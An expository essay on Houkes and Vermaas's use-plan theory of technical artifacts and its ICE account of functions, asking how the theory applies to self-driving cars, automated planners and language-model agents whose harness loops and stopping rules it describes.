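# Use-plan theory and artifacts that make and carry out their own plans

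## Use plans, designers and users

Use-plan theory is a philosophical account of technical artifacts, the objects that people make or select to serve a practical purpose, from tea bags to nuclear submarines. Wybo Houkes of Eindhoven University of Technology and Pieter Vermaas of Delft University of Technology have developed it since 2002. They start from what people do with an object, whereas most philosophers who write about artifacts start from what it is for. On their account, a designer works out a series of actions by which other people can reach a goal and tells them about it, and a user carries out the series. The object has a function only through what it contributes to such a series.

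In use-plan theory's examples, a person nearly always performs the actions, such as opening a car door, switching on a hair dryer or swallowing an aspirin. But a self-driving car selects its own manoeuvres, and an AI agent (a software system that takes actions such as fetching web pages or clicking buttons) may work through a long task after a one-sentence request. Whether the theory can describe these machines depends on what counts as a plan, a user and a designer.

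### The driver's plan

Houkes (2008), in *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, takes driving a car as his model case. Driving has a goal, and reaching it takes many smaller actions, from sitting down in the right seat to working the clutch. Some of these can come in any order, such as checking the fuel and fastening the seat belt. Others must follow a set order: the driver has to operate the clutch before she shifts gear, open the door before she switches on the radio, and switch on the radio before she picks another station.

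A plan, in this sense, is an ordered series of considered actions by which someone means to reach a goal. Houkes takes the idea from the philosophy of action, the study of what people do on purpose, and specifically from Michael Bratman's work on intentions and plans. The word "considered" distinguishes the plan, which the driver has in mind, from the driving that carries it out. A *use plan* is a plan that includes deliberately handling some object other than one's own body, so the driver's plan is a use plan for the car, its door, its hand brake and perhaps its spark plugs. Houkes gives no precise test for which objects count. Someone may walk through a park as part of a plan to meet people, but if that made the plan a use plan for the grass, nearly every plan would be a use plan and the notion would lose its interest.

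The user's goal determines which actions must come in order and which need not, an answer Houkes admits is so obvious that the question hardly looks like a real one. People with different goals follow different plans for the same car. Someone who wants to drive must release the hand brake at the right moment, but for someone who wants to sit in the garage and listen to the radio, releasing it is at best unnecessary.

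Houkes says that this structure depends on practical rationality, which he takes to include at least effectiveness and efficiency. As a first approximation, he leaves out other values. Fastening a seat belt makes driving safer and opening the passenger's door first is polite, but neither makes driving more effective. This approximation is rough for cars, since much of what people expect from a driver is caution. The earlier *Developing Plans of Use* (Vermaas and Houkes 2003) included more values. In that account, designers choose to develop plans that meet the prevailing requirements of safety and durability.

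A series of actions can be a plan even if it leaves a great deal open. Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *Technical Functions*, the book that gives the theory its fullest form, accept that no plan spells out every detail of every action. Skill fills in the rest, as when a driver steers without having planned each turn of the wheel before leaving home. MacIntyre (2015), in *Material Culture and Technological Determinism*, reports their further point that a looser plan often works better than a rigid one, because the person carrying it out can respond to changing circumstances.

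### Carrying out a plan

To use an artifact is to carry out a use plan for it. The plan need not be the usual one: a person who bakes an egg on a car's bonnet in the middle of Death Valley is using the car. Vermaas and Houkes break using down into seven steps, with a man called John and his wet hair as the example:

1. John wants dry hair and believes that his hair is wet.
2. He believes that carrying out a certain plan with the hair dryer will dry it.
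3. He believes that the circumstances are right, so that there is electricity, for instance.
4. He believes that he has the necessary skill.
5. He carries out the plan.
6. He looks at the result and compares it with what he wanted.
7. He decides whether he has reached the goal. If he has not, he can carry on, drop the goal, or choose another plan and fetch a towel.

Users do not go through all these steps, and Vermaas and Houkes do not suppose that they do. They offer a rational reconstruction, which adds after the fact the beliefs and decisions that a rational user should have had. They stress that the word "function" does not appear in the seven steps, because John can dry his hair without thinking about the dryer's function. The list also includes little bodily movement. Apart from the fifth step, it consists of wants, beliefs, an observation and a decision.

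The human driver fits the same pattern. She wants to be at work, believes that driving will get her there, that there is fuel in the tank and that she can handle the car, performs the actions, and notices whether she has arrived. Because the same person has the goal, picks the plan, moves the gear lever and judges the outcome, there is no reason in this example to ask which of these makes her the user.

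### Designing without making anything

In Houkes's account, a designer is someone who constructs a use plan and communicates it to others. The designer starts from a goal and develops an ordered series of actions that will achieve it. If the actions call for an object that does not exist, the designer also describes one and says how to manufacture it. Houkes calls this "product designing" and treats it as secondary, because the designer selects or describes the product for its role in the plan. Product designing is also optional, so someone who works out a new way to use an old tool and passes it on counts as a designer.

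Vermaas and Houkes reconstruct designing in nine steps that mirror those of using. The designer wants to help users toward their goal, and settles on the nearest version of it that is consistent and attainable. She believes that users will achieve it if they follow a certain plan with an object that has a certain physical capacity. She describes the object, checks the description against the plan, and communicates the plan. She then observes the users, some of whom will act somewhat differently than planned and get a somewhat different result. By comparing that result with the intended one, she learns whether to change the plan, the object or the instructions.

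A designer who hands over an object without communicating its use plan doesn't help anyone, and since she meant to help, she has acted irrationally. Telling a crew that a nuclear power station is for producing electricity is not enough, so someone trains them to run it. For simpler things, people can learn the plan from advertisements, pictures on the box or the object's shape, since they have learned that buttons are for pushing. Communication also determines which of a designer's many intentions count. Spencer Silver was looking for a strong glue and produced a very weak one, so the material failed under the glue plan. Another designer then constructed a plan for using the same material to hold removable notes in place, and that plan reached the public and worked.

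The philosopher Beth Preston thinks this picture is idealized. As MacIntyre presents her objection, people overwhelmingly learn to use things from other users, by imitation, apprenticeship and trial and error, and they can work a toaster without receiving a plan from its designer. This is hard to dispute as an account of how people learn, and Houkes concedes much of it. He grants that designers of teapots and toothbrushes mostly have to adopt users' existing habits, but he replies that the source of a plan matters less than who justifies and communicates it.

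He gives the case of a driver who trades in her old car for the same model with a catalytic converter and keeps filling it with leaded fuel. The fuel clogs the converter and the car runs badly. If the dealer told her to switch to unleaded, or the manual included the instruction, she used the car incorrectly. If she had no way of knowing, she is not to blame. Either way, the judgment depends on whether the designer's side communicated the change. This is a good reply, but it narrows the claim. The theory still works as an account of who is responsible for a plan, but less well as an account of how anyone came to have the plan.

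For Houkes, a person who constructs a plan and memorizes it without communicating it to anyone else is a borderline case of a designer. A person who passes on an existing plan without changing the plan or the object is not a designer.

### Rational use and proper use

Using an artifact means carrying out a plan, so anyone can judge the use by judging the plan. Use is *rational* when it is reasonable to expect the plan to reach its goal. MacIntyre lists the tests from *Technical Functions* and supplies his own examples. The plan's goals must not conflict, so a driver who has time for only one cannot plan both to have her car serviced and to arrive on time. The means must be available, so a plan to finish the laundry fails when the user knows that the detergent has run out. The beliefs behind the plan must be reasonable, which rules out a plan to ride a bicycle across the Atlantic.

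Use is *proper* when the plan is socially privileged, usually because recognized designers constructed and communicated it. Use can be rational without being proper, and vice versa. Vermaas and Houkes mention soothing a baby with the monotonous noise of a hair dryer, which one of them reports is effective. This use is rational but improper, since no manufacturer vouches for it. Someone who follows the manual to the letter uses the dryer properly but has to trust that the designers got it right. Drying one's hair in the shower is both improper and irrational, and Vermaas and Houkes suggest that warranty clauses on "improper use" apply primarily to cases like that.

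The meaning of "proper" changed a little over the years. In 2003, use was proper if it followed the plan that designers had made for the artifact. In the 2010 book, it is proper if a community deems the plan acceptable, which may have nothing to do with rationality. The book's example is of prisoners who escape by knotting bedsheets into a rope, which is effective but improper because it breaks the law. MacIntyre finds this definition unhelpful, and he has a point. By the same reasoning, a ladder or the key to the front door is improperly used whenever a prisoner escapes with it, and it is unclear whether a use that nobody has either approved or forbidden, such as the egg on the bonnet, is improper or neutral. The definition in *Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas 2009) combines the two versions and is the most useful. There, proper use means carrying out a plan that has become a social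 institution, typically because acknowledged designers made it and passed it on.

### Who may be a designer

Use-plan theory reserves the construction of plans for designers, but users often invent uses too. Houkes counts them as designers when they work out a plan and tell others about it, as gardeners did when they discovered that beer keeps slugs off vegetables. His analysis "concerns roles", he writes, and makes no claim about which agents may play them, so an engineer is a user when she brushes her teeth. Vermaas and Houkes had already defined designers as broadly as possible, to include any agent who develops a use plan and communicates it to other agents. The 2010 book applies this definition to the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell was a designer when he developed it to aid the hard of hearing, as were the engineers who adapted it for general communication, and so are parents who use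 a phone to listen in on their sleeping children.

Houkes distinguishes professionals by their experience and expertise, which may improve their plans, and by a division of labour that gives their plans a social and legal standing that a gardener's lacks. Neither makes a professional's plan rational by definition. In *Technical Artefacts and Agentive Roles*, Houkes and Vermaas (2015) later expand the list of roles into a system that includes user, maker, product designer and manufacturer. They also explore how to extend it to sociotechnical systems, which combine people, technical objects and social rules.

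Houkes made the remark about roles in answer to a point about gardeners and engineers, and he does not extend it to artificial designers or users. Although the roles are open to anyone, other passages count against extending the remark to machines. He calls his analysis intentionalist, meaning that it refers explicitly to the beliefs, desires and intentions of designers and users. The 2003 paper describes action theory as dealing with "conscious agents", and according to the preface to the 2010 book, no one can properly analyse technical functions without regard to the beliefs and actions of human beings.

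### Where the theory came from

Houkes and Vermaas first set out the account in *Design and use as plans* (2002), a *Design Studies* paper written with Kees Dorst and Marc de Vries. The paper used the term "user plan" and separated a cycle of plan design from a cycle of artifact design. Houkes and Vermaas were then postdoctoral researchers in a Delft programme on the "dual nature" of technical artifacts, the idea that adequately describing an artifact requires mentioning both its physical make-up and people's intentions toward it. They name the philosopher Randall Dipert, who had applied action theory to artifacts in the 1990s, as an important inspiration.

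One view that Vermaas and Houkes criticized was the engineers' usual picture of design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the philosophy of technology describes it as a chain of translations in which a client's wishes become a list of functions that the device must perform, the functions become physical specifications, and the specifications become a blueprint. Vermaas and Houkes objected that users think about their goals, not functions, and that somebody still has to show them how to reach those goals with the device after the blueprint is finished.

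The other target was philosophical work on artifacts. *Actions versus functions* (2004), in *The Monist*, criticizes this work for focusing on a single feature of artifacts, that they have functions, and for either making functions the essence of artifacts or borrowing a general theory built mainly for biological organs. The 2009 paper turns this criticism into a dilemma. If one can describe using and designing without functions, functions are not basic to artifacts. Otherwise one needs a definition of function, and the one Houkes and Vermaas defend, their ICE theory, relies on use plans. The second half of the argument is only as strong as the ICE theory, so a defender of functions could respond by challenging that theory.

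Vermaas and Houkes also limited the scope of their early work, writing in 2003 that their analysis seemed less suitable for software design, which may centre on describing something that performs certain functions and much less on developing a plan of use. This possible limitation now matters for cars, since software can drive them.

### When the car does the driving

Suppose a passenger gets into a self-driving car, names a destination and looks out of the window. The order in which the car brakes, steers and changes lanes still matters, because another order would not get her there. Yet nobody in the car performs these actions or has considered them. The passenger has a goal and can tell whether she has arrived, so she covers the beginning and end of the seven steps but not the middle.

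Lawyers have reached a similar point. *Acting with AI* (2026) deals with liability for harm that arises when a person and an AI system work through a task together. A court must then establish who did what, who authorized it and where the plan went wrong. The paper uses Bratman's theory of planning on the ground that a user's intentions are hard to prove when the instructions were vague, and that nobody can yet read a neural network's inner workings reliably enough for a courtroom.

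The meaning of "user" has begun to change. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request for its services, and allows that this may be another AI. For Houkes, a user is whoever carries out a use plan. With a hair dryer, the two definitions would pick out the same person if switching it on counted as a request. The passenger in a self-driving car makes the request, but it is unclear how much of any plan she carries out. When the car chooses and performs the driving actions, it is also unclear whose plan it is and whether use-plan theory still applies.

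## How a use plan gives an artifact its function

In use-plan theory an artifact has its function relative to a plan, so anyone unsure whose plan a self-driving car carries out will also be unsure what the car is for. *The ICE-function theory*, a chapter of *Technical Functions* (Houkes and Vermaas 2010), gives the conditions under which someone can justifiably say that an object has a certain function. It does not treat the function as a property inside the object, like its weight or wiring. De Ridder (2006) adopts the theory in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations* and admits he is putting it crudely when he writes that "artifacts by themselves do not have functions". They get their functions from designers and users who have plans and reasons.

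The letters stand for three older kinds of theory. On an *intentional* theory, a function is an effect that some agent intends, but this leaves open whose intentions count, and which ones. The *causal-role* theory, which the philosopher Robert Cummins published in 1975, identifies an item's functions roughly with its causal contributions to a larger system. But an artifact makes many contributions, and a broken one doesn't make the contribution it is for. *Evolutionist* theories derive functions from a history of variation and selection. For example, a chair is for sitting on because earlier chairs were good for sitting on and so people kept making them, but a new invention has no such history.

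Houkes and Vermaas wanted a theory that covers all these cases, and they set four requirements before building it. The theory had to distinguish an artifact's lasting "proper" functions from passing, accidental ones, allow for malfunction, require some support for every claim about a function, and give sensible results for innovations. They concede that the list is partly arbitrary and invite anyone who disagrees to construct another list and another theory.

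### The definition

Houkes and Vermaas gave the definition a compact form in *Produced to Use*. Relative to a use plan *p* and an account *A*, an agent *a* justifiably ascribes the capacity to φ to an item *x* as its function if and only if these conditions hold:

- I: *a* believes that *x* has the capacity to φ, and also believes that *p* leads to its goals partly because of this capacity.
- C: *a* can justify both beliefs by means of *A*.
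- E: either *a* has communicated *p* to other agents and testified to these beliefs, or *a* has received *p* along with testimony that the designer, *d*, holds them.

The agent *a* is whoever makes the claim, such as the designer, a user or a shop assistant. The item *x* is the object. The Greek letter φ (phi) stands for a verb, such as "heat water", and the capacity to φ must be physicochemical, meaning that *x* has it because of its materials and structure. The goals of the plan *p* usually go beyond φ-ing. People who heat water in a coffee maker, for example, want coffee. The account *A* is the evidence or explanation that supports the two beliefs. De Ridder describes how much it can vary. A newcomer may have only what somebody told him or the words on the package, a hobbyist who takes his appliances apart knows something about their insides, and an engineer has scientific explanations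 and tests of prototypes.

The 2004 wording of condition E, which De Ridder quotes, concerned only the designers, who must have selected *x* for its capacity and communicated *p* to others. The 2009 wording requires the person ascribing the function to be a link in the chain of communication. Suppose an archaeologist digs up an unfamiliar tool and correctly works out the plan that its makers once passed on to one another. She meets the older condition but not the newer one, at least until she tells other people about the plan.

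### One coffee maker, two people

Houkes and Vermaas illustrate a use plan with someone making coffee, who pours water into the pot, fills a filter with grounds and continues until there is a fresh cup. The plan covers the use of the grounds as well as the machine. For an ordinary electric machine, φ could be heating water and passing it through the grounds.

The designer believes that her machine can heat water. She also believes that people who fill the tank, put in the filter, press the switch and wait will get coffee, partly because the machine heats the water. The heating is only part of the reason because the plan also depends on fresh grounds and a filter. Her two beliefs meet I. Her account *A* includes the physics of heating elements and the results of prototype trials, so she can justify both beliefs and meets C. She meets E when she writes the manual and puts pictures on the box,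 because she is then passing on the plan and vouching for the machine.

The user has the same two beliefs in a vaguer form, and he need not know what a heating element is. His account *A* may be just the leaflet in the box. He meets condition E because he received the plan with testimony that the designer believes in it, even if he has never met her. De Ridder allows this testimony to come through a label, a salesperson or a sister who has just bought the same thing.

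For this user, one leaflet serves both C and E. It gives him the plan and the designer's word, which is also his evidence. De Ridder defends this arrangement by assuming that designers are generally competent, meaning they tend to have correct beliefs about their products and to communicate truthfully. If so, a layperson who knows what the designer intended needs no other support, not even experience with the artifact. The user's justification therefore depends on somebody else having a better one. Taking the machine apart would improve his *A*, but he would still need to get the plan from someone.

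Some claims about functions fail these conditions. De Ridder's mad designer, who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks, may be sincere, but no respectable account supports his belief, so he fails C. The beaked masks of seventeenth-century plague doctors are a harder case. They never had the capacity to protect anyone from plague, but Juvshik recounts in *Function Essentialism about Artifacts* that people kept making them into the nineteenth century because they thought bad air spread the disease. C requires justification, not truth, so a doctor who relied on the best medicine of his day was arguably justified in ascribing the protective function to them.

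Condition E has an odd and somewhat unattractive consequence. Someone who builds a coffee machine, uses it and never tells anyone about it cannot justifiably ascribe a function to it, even though he has justified beliefs about a capacity that the machine really has. The reason is that the theory treats designing as something one does for other people.

### One tablet, two functions

People take aspirin either in an occasional high dose for pain or in a lower daily dose to prevent cardiovascular problems. Houkes and Vermaas count these as two use plans because they have different goals. The tablet's function is to relieve pain relative to the older plan and to prevent clots relative to the newer one, and under each plan the other effect is incidental. Both plans can apply to the same tablet, so analysing its chemistry cannot show which function it has. The tablet gained its newer function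 when a second group of designers, in the theory's broad sense, constructed and communicated another plan for the existing product.

The belief that a plan succeeds *because of* a capacity separates an object's functions from the other things it can do. A car's capacity to make noise is as real as its capacity to transport people, but nobody believes that driving gets people to work because of the noise. De Ridder makes a similar point about an electric guitar, which a player in a rock-star mood can quite rationally use to smash loudspeakers, so knowing everything a guitar can cause is not enough to know what it is for.

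If the plan changes, the functions can change too. Many coffee makers gurgle as the tank runs dry. If the instructions are to pour once the gurgling stops, the noise helps people carry out the plan, and gurgling is one of the machine's functions. If people are instead meant to wait for a light, the gurgling has no function.

Anyone with a workable idea and a listener can create a function of this sort. *Of marigold beer* (2003), a reply to Vermaas and Houkes's early version of the theory, objects that accounts like theirs, which rely on intentions and leave out reproduction, fail to separate proper functions from accidental ones. In their 2009 paper, Houkes and Vermaas reduce this problem by appealing to the social standing of plans. Some plans play a role in a network of responsibilities and requirements, while others are only recommendations. On this view, a screwdriver is not a paint-can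 opener even though people open paint cans with it.

*Social Norms in Artefact Use* (Scheele 2006) explains this status as the social enforcement of a stable pattern of use. People often stand on chairs, but that use carries no special norms, and a person who falls off a swivel chair can only blame himself. A driver whose car will not start can go to the manufacturer. Scheele adds that if everybody took up a new use, the proper function would soon change, whatever the designer had in mind. This answers the objection, but it relies on society, which is outside the definition, to settle which plan has priority. The three conditions settle only whether a capacity is a function relative to a given plan.

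### Functions that an object fails to perform

A worn-out light bulb still has the function of giving light. The ICE theory allows for such cases because the beliefs it requires must be justified but can be false. In De Ridder's example, a practical joker removes the microphone from a man's phone. The owner has good reason to believe that the phone will carry his voice to his mother, so he justifiably ascribes that function to it, and the phone counts as malfunctioning.

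Once he discovers the fault, he no longer believes that the phone can transmit his voice, so he fails condition I and the phone loses its function. This gets things backwards, since he calls the phone broken because it is still for making calls. De Ridder would extend condition I to cover the belief that the object has *or should have* the capacity and, for normal wear, the knowledge that it used to have it. He considers this in line with Houkes and Vermaas's thinking but does not attribute it to them, and their 2009 definition still requires the belief that the object has the capacity.

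De Ridder justifies the claim that an artifact "should have" worked by appealing to its designers. He compares a car that has started every morning for a year and one day does not with a car whose monotonous sound has regularly put a child to sleep and one day fails to. Past experience supports both expectations. But the owner also has reason to believe that competent engineers built the car to provide transport, which gives him a stronger claim that it ought to start, one he would have had even on the first morning.

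Houkes and Vermaas treat malfunction, roughly, as proper use that is not effective. Someone can follow a recognized plan and still not reach the goal, because recognized designers make mistakes. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, proposes that a failure counts as a malfunction only when a competent operator is trying to use the artifact for its intended function, under the conditions its designers had in mind, and the function is physically possible. A car without petrol has not malfunctioned, nor has a computer in the hands of a two-year-old, nor a perpetual-motion machine. Baker does not use the notion of a use plan, but her conditions about skill and circumstances match two of the beliefs John needed to switch on his hair dryer rationally, which suggests that it is hard to explain malfunction without describing the plan that should have worked.

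### Whether functions are essential

Baker starts from functions, one of the approaches that Houkes and Vermaas oppose. She holds that a telephone is essentially a telephone, and that being one entails having the intended function of letting people communicate over a distance. Juvshik divides this view, function essentialism, into two claims. The first is that every artifact has some function, without which it would not be an artifact. The second is that each kind of artifact has a function that all its members have and nothing else has.

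Houkes and Vermaas answer this view with a dilemma. Either use and design can be described without functions, or the description needs a definition of function, and theirs relies on plans. They maintain that the ICE theory meets their four requirements, while every existing evolutionist theory, which might define functions without plans, fails them.

An essentialist can accept the ICE theory and still escape the dilemma, because a feature can be essential to a thing even though it has an explanation in more basic terms. On the usual view, being H₂O is essential to water, and chemists explain H₂O by way of hydrogen and oxygen. Baker's position has room for this reply, although she does not discuss Houkes and Vermaas. She holds that a driver's licence could not exist in a world without beliefs and intentions, and she counts such things as fully real. A telephone's function could likewise depend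 on the beliefs, plans and testimony of designers, even if the telephone could not exist without that function. This reply seems right. The dilemma shows that functions are not basic, but it takes a further argument to show that artifacts can lose or change them.

On Baker's account, as *The threat of thinking things into existence* (2020) summarizes it, an artifact's proper function is the purpose that its designer or producer intended. An aspirin tablet made as a painkiller would then still be a painkiller when a patient takes it for a heart condition. Houkes and Vermaas use this example to argue against any view that ties an artifact's kind to its production alone. They also cite plate armour, whose new uses have replaced the old one.

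Other essentialists defend their view by appealing to narrower kinds. Crawford Elder, and Maarten Franssen with Peter Kroes, tie a function to a particular structure and history, so that the real kinds are things like the 1957 Eames desk chair or one model of Cartier watch. Juvshik replies that this excludes the general kinds chair and watch, and that such everyday kinds are what made essentialism attractive. He also gives examples of artifacts that seem to have no function, or not the usual one, such as a triangle cut out of cardboard for no purpose and a boat whose builder never wants it in the water.

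Houkes and Vermaas also list problems with plan relativity. If a place in a plan were enough to make something an artifact, running water would be one whenever it cools a nuclear power station, as would Jupiter whenever engineers use it to accelerate a space probe. An artifact would also cease to exist once its community forgot the plan. They therefore adopt a mixed definition, in which an object is an artifact because someone intentionally produced it for some purpose, and is a painkiller or a blood thinner because of a plan in which people justifiably ascribe that function to it.

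Juvshik lists Houkes and Vermaas among the essentialists, which is surprising because they criticize the view so strongly. But the mixed definition contains the word "function", and they can avoid treating function as basic only by using the ICE theory to restate it in terms of plans, beliefs and communication.

### Where the definition needs an agent

That translation leans on agents at every step. Houkes and Vermaas wrote it for objects that people handle, and their definition does not mention machines that choose and perform a series of actions themselves. A self-driving car puts it under strain at these points:

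- The plan has goals, and a plan has goals because somebody wants something. The passenger wants to be at work. It is an open question whether a lane change serves any goal besides hers.
- The ascriber *believes* that the object has a capacity and that the plan succeeds partly because of it. The car's engineers have beliefs like this about its sensors and brakes. Nobody has them about the exact series of manoeuvres that the car will perform this morning, because nobody knows the series in advance.
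- The ascriber can *justify* these beliefs. A manufacturer can try out a plan for making coffee before it sells the machine. With a plan that does not exist until the car is on the road, the most it can test beforehand is how the car makes plans.
- The designer *communicates* the plan to other agents and *testifies* to her beliefs about it. The car selects its manoeuvres and then performs them, so nobody hands them over for someone else to carry out. Even if they appear on a screen, it is doubtful whether a display that no person wrote counts as testimony.
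- The user *receives* the plan, with testimony about what a designer believes. The passenger received instructions for the app, the doors and the seat belt, but no plan for driving.

For a coffee maker, all of these points concern one plan, and it is obvious which one. For a ride in a self-driving car, *p* could be either of two plans. If *p* is the few things the passenger does, the car has the function of transporting her, and the conditions hold much as they do for the coffee maker. If *p* is the series of manoeuvres the car performs, no one meets condition E, because no one has communicated or received that plan.

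## Which parts of the plan move into the machine

In a self-driving car, the passenger's few actions are a *user's plan*, and the car's manoeuvres are a *machine's plan*, a sequence of actions that an artifact itself selects or constructs and then performs. A hair dryer has no machine's plan. Most machines fall somewhere between these two, taking over some parts of what a person would otherwise have to plan.

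Someone who drives an ordinary car to work has to settle six things:

- the goal, which is to be at work by nine
- the order of the steps, such as the clutch before the gear lever
- the conditions for branching, such as taking the tunnel if the bridge is closed
- the choice of means, such as the car instead of the bus
- monitoring and revision, such as noticing that the traffic has stopped and changing the route
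- the decision to stop, because she has arrived or because she has given up

Settling a step is different from performing it. A machine can perform a hundred steps without having settled any of them.

### Fixed programmes and control loops

A washing machine carries out the steps of a plan, but people chose those steps. Before it left the factory, engineers settled the order in which it fills, heats, turns the drum, drains and spins. They also wrote the conditions for varying those steps, and the machine only checks which ones apply. If the water is too cold, the heater stays on, and if the clothes have bunched up on one side, many machines slow the drum and try to spread them out before spinning.

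Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014) argue in *The actor's view of automated planning and acting* that machines such as automatic vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers do not strictly need to deliberate, that is, to reason about what to do. These machines face a single task or a fixed environment, and engineers have removed the hard problems in advance.

The washing machine's decision to stop is just as simple. Researchers who write programs for artificial agents distinguish goals to *do* something from goals that something *be* the case. The washing machine has the first kind of goal. It stops when its programme ends, whether or not the shirts are clean, and the user checks them and decides whether to wash them again.

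A conventional cruise control is almost the reverse. It measures the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver set, adjusts the engine, and repeats this until she switches it off. It has hardly any order of steps, but it has taken over monitoring and correcting one quantity. So the parts of a plan do not move into machines in any fixed order, and a single scale from "less automatic" to "more automatic" would rank these two machines arbitrarily.

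*J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation from the engineering association SAE International, does not count conventional cruise control as driving automation because the device does not respond to events outside the car. It does count adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead. This system takes over some of the driver's monitoring, but she still has to watch the road, and she also has to watch the device and brake if it fails to keep its distance in a curve.

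### Choosing from a library

Houkes took his notion of a plan from Michael Bratman's work on intention, which also influenced a family of computer programs called belief-desire-intention agents. For a long time, programmers wrote a library of plans for these agents to choose from, because having the machine work out a new plan took too much computing.

Suppose a hospital robot has to take a blood sample to the third floor. Its library contains one plan for using the lift, if the lift is working, and another for asking a porter to carry the sample, if somebody is nearby. The robot checks these conditions against its sensor readings, picks a plan, fills in details such as the floor number, and starts. If the lift does not come, it can switch to the porter. The machine now chooses the means and does some of the revising, while people still set the order of steps inside each plan and the conditions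 for using it.

Ghallab and colleagues call the entries in such a library "skills", since they can contain loops, conditions and processes that run side by side. Their larger example is a system for managing a harbour, modelled on the port of Bremen, which handles millions of cars a year. At the top is a six-step plan that someone can write by hand: unload the cars, unpack them, store them, wait for an order, treat them, deliver them. This plan never changes, so the system doesn't need to find it. It does have to work out what "store" involves for each car, given the car's brand, the space available and any damage from the voyage.

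A manager can therefore treat "store" as one action, though the machine carries it out through a set of interacting procedures. Whether people or the machine set the order of steps depends on how finely one describes the steps.

### Building a new sequence

Ghallab and colleagues describe planning, informally, as choosing and organizing actions for some purpose. The *classical planning problem* is the simplest exact version. It consists of:

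- a finite set of states, *S*
- a finite set of actions, *A*
- a transition function, γ, which takes a state and an action that is possible in it and gives the next state
- a start state, *s*₀
- a goal, *g*, which is a list of facts that have to be true at the end

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads, under γ, from *s*₀ to a state in which every fact in *g* is true. A planner is a program that takes the problem and looks for a plan.

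In a common notation, which goes back to a 1971 program called STRIPS, a state is simply the set of facts that are true in it. Each action *a* has a set of facts that it requires, pre(*a*), a set that it makes true, add(*a*), and a set that it makes false, del(*a*). If the state *s* contains everything in pre(*a*), then

γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

That is, one crosses out what the action makes false and writes in what it makes true.

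Take a robot with one gripper. It is in a hall with a parcel on the floor, and the door to the office is shut. The goal is for the robot to be in the office with the parcel in its gripper. It has three actions:

| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | robot in hall, gripper empty, door shut | door open | door shut |
| Pick up the parcel | robot in hall, gripper empty, parcel on floor | parcel in gripper | gripper empty, parcel on floor |
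| Go through the door | robot in hall, door open | robot in office | robot in hall |

A planner can solve this by searching forward from the start:

1. The robot can open the door or pick up the parcel. It cannot go through a shut door.
2. Suppose the planner tries picking up the parcel first. The gripper is then full, so the robot cannot open the door, and it cannot go through either. This is a dead end, and the planner returns to the start.
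3. It tries opening the door. Now the robot can pick up the parcel or go through.
4. If it goes through, it is in the office without the parcel, and none of the three actions is possible there. The planner goes back one step.
5. It tries picking up the parcel. The only action now possible is going through the door.
6. The robot goes through, and both facts in the goal are true.

The robot could perform the three actions, once each, in six orders, but only one works: open, pick up, go through. The planner found that order without anyone having written it down, so in this case the order of steps has moved into the machine.

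The choice of means has moved only partly into the machine. A person with a parcel under one arm would push the handle down with an elbow, but the planner cannot find this option because the engineers who wrote the table did not include elbows. Monitoring has not moved at all. If a colleague shuts the door after the robot has picked up the parcel, the rest of the plan is useless, and nothing in it checks whether the door is still open. Classical planning assumes that nothing changes except through the listed actions and that each action always has its listed effect.

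Ghallab and colleagues object that the field has produced many planners but few *actors*, systems that also carry plans out. They illustrate what an actor needs with a traveller going from Trento to Canberra. She books the long flight first and the shorter legs around it, and leaves lunch at Milan airport undecided. She breaks "take the train" down into buying a ticket, finding the platform and finding the right carriage. When a problem in Hong Kong makes her miss the last connection from Sydney, she has to plan again. Ghallab and colleagues think an actor will simply carry out a plan made in advance only in exceptional circumstances.

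### One action at a time

A language-model agent does most of its planning in the way the traveller handles lunch. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of AI systems that write software, separates the agent into two components. The language model is a trained neural network that takes in text and returns text, and it never acts on its own. The *harness* is ordinary program code around the model, and it does the acting. Together they run a loop:

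1. The harness starts a history that contains the user's task.
2. It sends the model the history and a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command.
3. The model returns a response.
4. If the response requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the history and goes back to step 2.
5. If the response requests no tool, the harness hands it to the user as the final answer.

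Most coding agents work more or less like this. It is the most common pattern among the eleven whose source code *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined. One of them keeps the code around the model as small as possible to see how much the model can do on its own.

*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) describes an agent repairing a bug in a login system. The model searches the code for the bug, then searches some utility files, reads one file from each place, compares them, writes a fix and runs the tests. When the tests fail, it writes a different fix and runs them again. An engineer writes a washing machine's conditional instructions in advance, but nobody wrote this agent an instruction to try another fix if the tests failed. The model produced the order of steps, the branches, the means and the revisions during the run. The paper considers this a weakness because nothing limits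 how many fixes the model may try, and there is no procedure for working out why the first one failed.

Earlier systems kept more of the plan outside the model. Some passed the problem to a separate planner of the kind that solved the parcel problem, while others used hand-written prompts to make the model reason step by step (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Pipelines*). Developers then began to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes without prescribing the steps, and planning became part of what the models learned. Sang and colleagues even define the newer kind of agent as one whose behaviour is identical to the model's.

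In the agents of 2026, at least, the harness still determines part of the plan. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) uses the same loop to drive a robot, but allows only one tool call per turn because the results of physical actions are hard to predict. It also makes evaluation a tool whose use is not left to the model.

The model and the harness most visibly share the work of deciding when to stop. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) lists four ways for a run to end. The model can call a special tool to report success or failure, or it can reply without requesting any tool. Otherwise, the harness ends the run after three failed attempts to recover from an error or at a fixed limit on the number of turns. The harness also tracks the last twenty tool calls. If the model keeps repeating a call after a warning, the harness pauses and asks the user what to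 do.

Limits of this kind matter because agents can loop forever when no effective limit covers the loop, as *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes. But reaching a limit doesn't show whether the job is done. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), reaching the limit ends the run with an error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a better arrangement and likens the loop to a thermostat. After each action, a separate check compares the current state with the goal, and if several steps bring no progress, the program turns to a human. Such a check gives the agent a goal that something *be* the case. Without one, the run normally ends when the model stops requesting tools, which is only as good a sign of success as the model's judgment.

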